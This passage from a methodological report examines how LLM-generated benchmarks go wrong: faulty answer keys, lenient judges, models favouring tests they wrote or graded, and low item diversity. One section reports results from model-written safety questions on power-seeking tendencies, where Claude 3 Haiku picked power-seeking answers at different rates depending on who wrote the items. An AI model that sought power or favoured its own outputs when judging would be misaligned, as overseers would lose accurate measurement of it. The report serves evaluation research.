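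LLM judges can be too lenient. An audit of the LoCoMo benchmark by penfieldlabs found errors in 6.4% of the reference answers and reported that the benchmark's LLM judge accepted up to 63% of deliberately wrong answers. A judge this lenient hides some of the errors in the reference answers, but it also hides mistakes made by the systems it grades.

*From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) repeats the 6.4% figure as a reported estimate, which doesn't make the figure more certain. It adds that a few similar errors have been reported in LongMemEval. It also objects to LoCoMo questions that require judging a person rather than remembering something, such as one whose reference answer is "Middle-class or wealthy". Reviewers could reasonably disagree about whether such an answer is an error.

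*Mnemosyne* (2025), a paper about a memory system of the same name, describes a similar case. One LoCoMo question is what John's degree might be in, and the reference answer is political science, public administration or public affairs. The system answered mechanical engineering, which its developers believe the conversation clearly supports, but the LLM judge marked it wrong because it didn't match the reference answer. Developers have an obvious reason to look for faulty reference answers where their own system was marked wrong. A fair audit would also check the questions where it was marked right, because a faulty reference answer may have helped it there.

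An error rate of 6.4% in the answer key matters little when systems score 50%, but it matters a lot when scores are high. If a system scores 90% and the judge marks it wrong on every faulty question, almost two-thirds of its apparent failures come from errors in the key.

*MOSAIC* (2026), a memory benchmark with text, images, audio and video, reports a more careful audit by its own developers. People reviewed 100 questions, 70 that had failed a model's check and 30 that had passed, and then another 100 that had passed. They judged the reference answer correct for 97.7% of the questions that had passed but only 55.7% of those that had failed. The simple average over the first 100, 69%, is far too low for the benchmark as a whole because failed questions made up 70% of that sample but only about 14% of all candidates. After weighting for this, the developers estimate that 97.8% (95% CI 96.3–99.4%)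 of the answers to the 784 answerable questions in the released benchmark are correct.

In the audit, the model's check was good at separating reliable questions from doubtful ones, but more than half of the questions it rejected had correct answers. The released set includes 44 rejected questions that people restored. A developer who relied on the model alone would have lost these, and probably some of the most difficult sound questions too.

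An audit can itself be faulty. *RealCompanion* (2026), a benchmark built from real conversations, used a model that had neither built nor verified any of the entries to review all 1,533 of them. The model's first instructions misdescribed the reference answers for one type of entry and gave no guidance on another. Correcting them removed about 600 flags. People then read samples of the remaining flagged entries and confirmed a fault in half to three-quarters of them, depending on the type of flag. Counting every flag as an error would therefore have greatly overstated the number of errors in the benchmark.

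The same audit found that close to a fifth of the written reasons behind the reference answers were wrong, compared with seven of the 1,533 reference answers. A reviewer who checks only the answers would miss most of these faults, yet they affect the scores if a judge uses the reasons to grade new answers. InMind's judge relies on such reasons, so it matters that Li and colleagues had experts confirm the facts behind each connection.

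## How the model that writes the items biases the results

Even when every item in a benchmark is sound, the benchmark as a whole can favour the model that wrote it, repeat a few situations, or rank models differently from a human-written test of the same ability.

### Self-bias in translation tests

Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, measure self-bias with ranks. Let $\theta_{i,o}$ be the average rank of model $i$ on the benchmark that model $o$ runs, where 1 is best, and let $M$ be the set of models. Then

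$$\mathrm{bias}_i=\theta_{i,i}-\frac{1}{|M|-1}\sum_{o\neq i}\theta_{i,o}$$

A negative value means that a model ranks better on its own benchmark than on the others'.

The experiment used Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. Each model wrote 200 texts per language direction, all three translated them, and the model that wrote them graded the translations from 1 to 6. The main results cover translation into English from Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo. Xu and colleagues avoided widely used languages because the models translate them almost perfectly, which leaves little room for bias to show.

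| Model | Rank on Gemini's benchmark | Rank on GPT-4.1's benchmark | Rank on Claude's benchmark | Self-bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.222 | 1.509 | 1.457 | −0.261 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.525 | 1.222 | 1.506 | −0.294 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.564 | 1.782 | 1.123 | −0.550 |

Each model came first on its own benchmark. Claude came last on both of the others, so its self-bias is 1.123 − (1.564 + 1.782)/2, or −0.550. Gemini, however, showed no self-bias on Kurdish.

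Ties can inflate the self-bias figure. Three ranks without ties add up to 6, but the ranks on each benchmark here add up to between 4.1 and 4.5, so many translations must have tied for the better rank. These ties improve every model's rank, including that of the model that wrote the benchmark. But they can't explain why each model came first on its own test.

Xu and colleagues tested the effects of writing and grading separately. They had an independent translation metric score the model-written texts, and they had the models grade translations of human-written texts.

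| What the model does | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the texts | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
| Grades the translations | −0.302 | −0.443 | −0.303 |
| Does both | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |

Models showed more bias when they both wrote the test items and graded the answers than when they only wrote the items. Xu and colleagues conclude that the two biases compound, but only Claude's results clearly fit this, because Gemini and GPT-4.1 showed more bias when they only graded than when they did both. The comparison is rough because the texts differ, but grading looks like the larger source of bias. A developer who can bring in only one outside model should probably use it as the judge.

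A model that writes test items can also score better on them by leaving out material it handles poorly. When the models wrote a reference translation along with each text, the texts became easier to translate. For Gemini's Bemba texts, the average error score fell from 8.49 to 2.73. A dialogue generator that writes a query together with its expected answer might similarly favour connections it can explain.

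Self-bias matters most when the models being compared perform similarly. When the same three models ranked weaker open models on Bemba, all three produced the same order.

### Self-bias in question answering

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, compared generated tests with human-written ones. Because tests differ in difficulty, they divide a model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a group of reference models. Self-bias is the difference between this ratio on the model's own test and on the human test:

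$$\mathcal{B}(m)=\frac{\mathrm{acc}_{\text{own}}(m)}{\overline{\mathrm{acc}}_{\text{own}}}-\frac{\mathrm{acc}_{\text{human}}(m)}{\overline{\mathrm{acc}}_{\text{human}}}$$

On this measure, a positive value favours the model that wrote the test. The average across seven models was 0.103 for maths and 0.058 for language understanding. A model that was exactly average on the human-written maths test would therefore score about 10% above average on the maths test it wrote itself. The human-written tests are an imperfect baseline because some of the models had apparently seen them in training.

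Most of the bias came from wrong answer keys. A model that makes a mistake when writing the key tends to repeat it when taking the test, so its wrong answer counts as correct. Yuan and colleagues estimated this effect by keeping human-written questions and replacing only the answers with the model's. Wrong keys accounted for 67% of the measured effects in maths and 80% in language understanding. The choice of subject matter accounted for 18% and 11% respectively, and writing style for 15% and 9%.

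SILENCER proposes a remedy of the same name, in which the generators share their lists of topics, paraphrase one another's questions, and correct their answers after seeing the other models' answers. The developers then pool the questions, giving more weight to generators whose results agree with those from the whole pool.

| Maths test | Self-bias | Correlation with the human-written test |
|---|---|---|
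| Single generator | 0.1205 | 0.786 |
| With shared topics, paraphrasing and corrected answers | 0.1002 | 0.837 |
| Also pooled across generators | 0.0218 | 0.922 |
| Also weighted | 0.0140 | 0.939 |

Pooling questions from several models accounts for most of the reduction in bias, probably because it dilutes each model's bias. If three models each have a bias of 0.10 on their own third of the questions and none on the rest, each has an overall bias of about 0.033. Yuan and colleagues measured 0.031 for unweighted pooling with three generators, and 0.008 with seven. The whole procedure uses about 30% more tokens. Dilution reduces the advantage that contributing models have over each other, but they may still share an advantage over a model outside the pool.

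### How far these results apply to dialogues

Xu and colleagues' closest test to dialogue used open-ended chat prompts, which each model wrote, answered and graded. In English, self-bias was −0.018 for Gemini, 0.005 for Claude and −0.205 for GPT-4.1. The paper describes bias in English and Korean as near zero, but GPT-4.1's was almost as large in English as in Bemba (−0.218). GPT-4.1's English benchmark also ranked the other two models better than their average elsewhere, so part of the −0.205 probably comes from ties. The style of an English dialogue is therefore unlikely to help the model that wrote it nearly as much as a text in Bemba would.

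The effect of wrong answer keys depends on how the answers are set. In CUE-Mem, the profile records that a user keeps succulents before any dialogue is written, so the generator can't miscalculate the answer. The risk is greater when the generator also decides whether a fact should change the advice. If it wrongly treats a food as dangerous with a certain medicine, it will write that error into the key and later score points for repeating it. LoCoMo-Plus has no fixed key, so the same risk comes from the judge instead.

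*RoleConflictBench* (2025), which tests how well models take account of the situation when a person's roles conflict, offers some evidence against self-bias in written scenarios. It produced the scenarios once with GPT-4.1 and once with another model. It concludes that GPT-4.1 had no advantage on its own scenarios, because Gemini 2.5 Flash did best on both versions and the ranking barely changed.

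A stable ranking doesn't establish that, because a model can have an advantage on its own items and still lose. Let $s_{XY}$ be the score of model $X$ on the items that model $Y$ wrote. The average home advantage of models A and B is

$$\frac{(s_{AA}-s_{BA})-(s_{AB}-s_{BB})}{2}$$

Suppose model A scores 70% on its own items and 62% on model B's, while B scores 75% on A's items and 77% on its own. B scores higher on both sets, but the formula still gives a home advantage of five points. Dialogue benchmarks with items from several models could easily report this figure if they recorded which model wrote each item.

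Bias can also enter at each stage of production. *AutoCodeBench* (2025), a set of generated programming problems, used only DeepSeek models to write and criticise the problems, and tracked scores through each stage on 3,600 of them. Removing easy problems hurt a smaller Qwen model more than the DeepSeek models. The criticism stage helped the DeepSeek model that did the criticising, but it helped OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro more than the DeepSeek model that wrote the code. Its developers expect a small overall bias towards DeepSeek.

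### Sameness across items

Xu and colleagues gave each text a random topic, length and style to add variety, but texts from the same model still resembled one another more than they resembled texts from other models. They measured similarity with chrF, which scores the overlap of short character sequences from 0 to 100, and averaged it over each text's five closest matches. GPT-4.1's Bemba texts scored 37.8 among themselves, compared with 32.3 against Gemini's and 31.6 against Claude's. Some of the similarity came from faulty output rather than style, since 22% of Gemini's texts in Bemba and Aymara repeated the same words over and over.

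For English texts, this difference nearly disappeared. That could mean that each model writes varied English, or that all of them write similar English. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, argue for the second explanation. They sampled 50 responses per model to each of 100 open-ended requests. In 79% of cases, the average embedding similarity among one model's responses was above 0.8, and the average between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models produced an identical motto for a self-help page.

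Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that answers to the same request are bound to be similar. They found that even pairs of responses with different ideas exceed a similarity of 0.8 in 20–32% of cases. Pairs in the original study exceeded it two to three times as often, so a real but smaller effect remains. The original study also had no human responses for comparison. Wenger and Kenett did compare models with people, according to *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), and found that models' answers to standard creativity tasks were much more similar to one another than people's were.

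Asking for variety helps less than it seems to. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for metaphors on 12 topics and then reworded the request, for example by telling the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. Rewording more than tripled one measure of how widely the embeddings were spread. But when a model sorted the responses by idea, the equivalent number of equally common ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which wasn't a significant increase. The most common idea's share did fall, from 48% to about 35% of the responses that the sorting model could classify.

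In dialogue benchmarks, a diversity score based on embeddings can rise even when no new situations are added. For example, an encoder would probably produce quite different embeddings for the two TriggerBench examples about a cello and a stethoscope bag left in a taxi, although they test nearly the same thing.

A simple formula estimates how much precision such near-duplicates cost. If $n$ items come in groups of $m$, and results within a group have a correlation of $\rho$, the set is worth about

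$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent items. With about six blueprints per seed and a correlation of 0.3 within each group, TriggerBench's 488 blueprints would be worth about 195 independent ones. Confidence intervals that treat all 488 as independent would then be too narrow by a factor of about 1.6.

Filtering for diversity has reduced self-bias modestly. Xu and colleagues chose the 50 texts least similar to the rest from each model's 200 and compared them with a random 50. When the independent metric graded the texts, self-bias went from −0.207 to −0.170 for Gemini, from −0.240 to −0.195 for GPT-4.1 and from −0.053 to 0.045 for Claude. When the models also graded, only Gemini's bias shrank noticeably, from −0.342 to −0.250, while GPT-4.1's and Claude's hardly changed. The method also requires generating four times as many texts as the final set contains. It might be more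 useful for dialogues if it compared the underlying situations instead of the wording.

### Whether models invent only familiar links

Li and colleagues took most of InMind's links from public documents because they expect models to rediscover links that models invented. They add that benchmarks built on such links over-represent the connections models already make without help. They don't test this argument.

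A link is often easier to find from one end than the other, but the argument assumes that both directions are equally easy. For example, a generator can think of lilies as a hazard when it starts from a cat more easily than it can get from lilies to cats. The early results on LoCoMo-Plus also count against a strong version of the claim. Models wrote those items, yet the best model in the original tests scored only 26% when given the whole conversation, although vague queries may explain part of that score.

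A weaker version of this claim, that models choose well-known material when given no guidance, has better support. *AutoBencher* (Li, Kaiyom and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4 tended to propose well-known topics in early trials, which made the tests too easy. It also cites an older benchmark whose questions came entirely from a model's memory. ChatGPT answered more than 97% of those questions correctly, compared with about 60% of AutoBencher's, which drew on outside sources. The benchmarks differ in other ways too, so the sources may not account for the whole difference.

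Basing items on documents only partly solves the problem. For InMind, models still chose which passages could support an item and which connection to draw from each. The documents are public, so the models under test may have learned the same facts from them. GPT-5-mini scored 84% when it could see the user's fact, which suggests that it was familiar enough with most of the links to recognize them once it saw what they connected. The documents mainly ensure that the links are true and give the generator less freedom to invent them.

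A direct test would be to put document-based and model-invented links through the same filters, then show a model the cue and the query together. If the argument is right, the model should correctly answer more of the queries that rely on invented links. Asking the same queries inside long histories would show whether familiarity also helps the model notice a connection unprompted.

### When a different writer changes the result

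A model's answers can depend heavily on whether a person or a language model wrote the questions. In 2022, Anthropic published about 24,500 multiple-choice safety questions on tendencies such as seeking power or wealth. People wrote roughly a third of them and a language model wrote the rest. In 2024, researchers gave both parts to newer models. The share of answers showing the tendency differed between the two parts by an average of 14 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Claude 3 Haiku. In the most extreme case, Haiku chose the power-seeking answer on 25% of the human-written questions and 88% of the model-written ones.

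The 88% figure may be wrong, because the researchers also found that the model-written answer key for power-seeking was entirely inverted. If they calculated the figure with that key, Haiku chose the power-seeking answer only 12% of the time, and the gap was 13 points in the other direction.

The researchers then had a newer model write fresh questions from the original definitions and examples. The average gap shrank to 2–3 points, but only after they also gave the model a list of topics from the human-written questions, so at least part of the original gap came from differences in topic. Closer agreement between the two sets doesn't establish which one measures the tendency better, and the human-written questions also had faults.

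Having a judge score the questions one at a time did little to reveal this. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, comes from a different developer than the original generator. It gave the model-written questions an average of 8.1 out of 10 and the human-written ones 7.2. A filter based on such scores would have kept more of the model-written questions, including any that gave misleading results about the model.

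### Whether generated tests are easier

In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo generate new versions of two reading tests, CondaQA and DROP. Researchers in the field judged how well the generated and human-written material followed each test's instructions, and preferred the generated material in five of six comparisons, mostly by small margins. But the generated material was generally easier for models. On DROP, which involves reasoning about quantities, GPT-4 Turbo scored 59.3 on the original questions and 81.8 on the generated ones.

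The ranking changed too. CondaQA tests negation, and its strictest measure requires a model to answer a question correctly for four versions of a passage.

| Model | Human-written | Written by GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 51.2% | 36.4% |
| o3-mini | 41.9% | 52.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 39.5% | 45.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 39.5% | 38.6% |
| GPT-4o | 37.2% | 47.7% |

All three OpenAI models did better on the items that an OpenAI model wrote, while the other two models did worse, and Llama fell from first to last. This pattern fits a self-bias across the OpenAI family, but judging by the percentages, each column covers only about 44 question sets, so chance could explain some of it. Gill and colleagues also dropped generated questions on which human answerers disagreed, which may have removed some difficult ones.

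AutoBencher shows that generated tests can also be harder than human ones. It works in five steps:

1. GPT-4 proposes topics within a subject such as history.
2. It writes questions using material that the models under test won't see, such as Wikipedia articles or the output of a maths program.
3. A test model answers the questions, and GPT-4 sees how accurate it was on each topic.
4. GPT-4 uses these results to propose harder topics, for eight rounds in total.
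5. The developers keep the topics that best combine difficulty, differences between models and unexpected rankings.

The paper reports that the best model made 22% more errors on the generated tests than on human-made ones, and that the correlation with existing rankings was 27% lower. Gemini Pro, for example, ranked sixth on average on the human-made economics tests but 16th on questions about Fordism, an approach to mass production. Human reviewers found errors in about 5% of the questions.

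The results vary more by subject than the averages suggest. The text describes improvements in every subject, but the results table shows the best model making errors on only 11% of the generated multilingual questions, compared with 61% of the human-written ones. That may be a misprint. In science, the error rate was 14% on questions generated without the search for hard topics, 47.5% on those generated with it, and 40% on the human-made tests. The extra difficulty therefore seems to depend on searching for weak spots, and the developers selected partly for unusual rankings.

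Other comparisons give mixed results. *How to Get Your LLM to Generate Challenging Problems for Evaluation* (2025) presents a method for writing problems that are difficult even for the model that generated them, and the resulting sets challenged all 15 models tested. In *The Illusion of Reasoning* (2026), five students compared generated maths problems with the originals. They judged 93 of 100 problems equal in difficulty for one benchmark and 94 of 100 for the other. Only one student judged each problem, though, and Gill and colleagues' results suggest that people's impressions may not predict which problems are hard for models.

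A search for dialogues that a model fails on also risks collecting unanswerable queries along with difficult ones. A program can confirm the answer to a hard maths problem, but no comparable tool can confirm that a vague remark about wanting more free time should remind an assistant of an exam. The search would therefore need a sufficiency check at every round.

### Keeping the roles apart

The usual advice is to use different models to write the items, filter them, take the test and judge the answers. The table shows what can happen when one model has two of these roles.

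| Shared roles | Likely effect on the results |
|---|---|
| Writer and test-taker | Raises the model's score through shared mistakes, style and choice of topics |
| Writer and judge | Makes the judge more likely to accept the writer's mistaken connections |
| Filter and test-taker | Lowers the score after a necessity check and raises it after a sufficiency check |
| Test-taker and judge | Raises the score if the judge prefers its own answers |

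InMind uses models from different developers for some of these roles. Its four extraction models came from Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek, while OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered the questions. But GPT-5-mini also judged its own answers, which Li and colleagues call the benchmark's most significant methodological gap. They argue that any favouritism would affect the retrieval systems and the version with the fact in view alike, so it couldn't have created the large difference between them. This argument is reasonable for a difference of nearly 70 points, but less reassuring for comparing GPT-5-mini with another developer's model.

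LoCoMo-Plus has more overlap between the models that wrote the items, answered them and judged the answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of its five writers and also its best performer, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was both a writer and the judge. Using five writers reduces each one's advantage. The ranking from a second judge, GPT-4o, agreed with the Gemini judge's, so favouritism is an unlikely explanation for the ranking, but GPT-4o had also written some of the items.

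Models from different developers aren't necessarily independent. The AutoCodeBench paper notes that model families increasingly learn from one another's outputs, which makes bias towards a family harder to measure. In Jiang and colleagues' data, responses from DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o had an average similarity of 0.81, although different companies built them. A benchmark that tests models from every major developer may have no fully independent model left to write its items. Its developers could instead score each model only on items written by other models, but the models would then take different tests, and the scores would need adjusting for difficulty.

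Separation also can't reveal a weakness that all the models share. If every available generator avoids the same kinds of situation, pooling their items leaves the same gap, and the models under test never face those situations. Finding such gaps takes items from another source, ideally written by people to the same specification and scored separately. InMind's 12 expert-written tasks are a start, but too few for this purpose. A model that solved 10 of them would have a 95% confidence interval of about 55–95% for its success rate.
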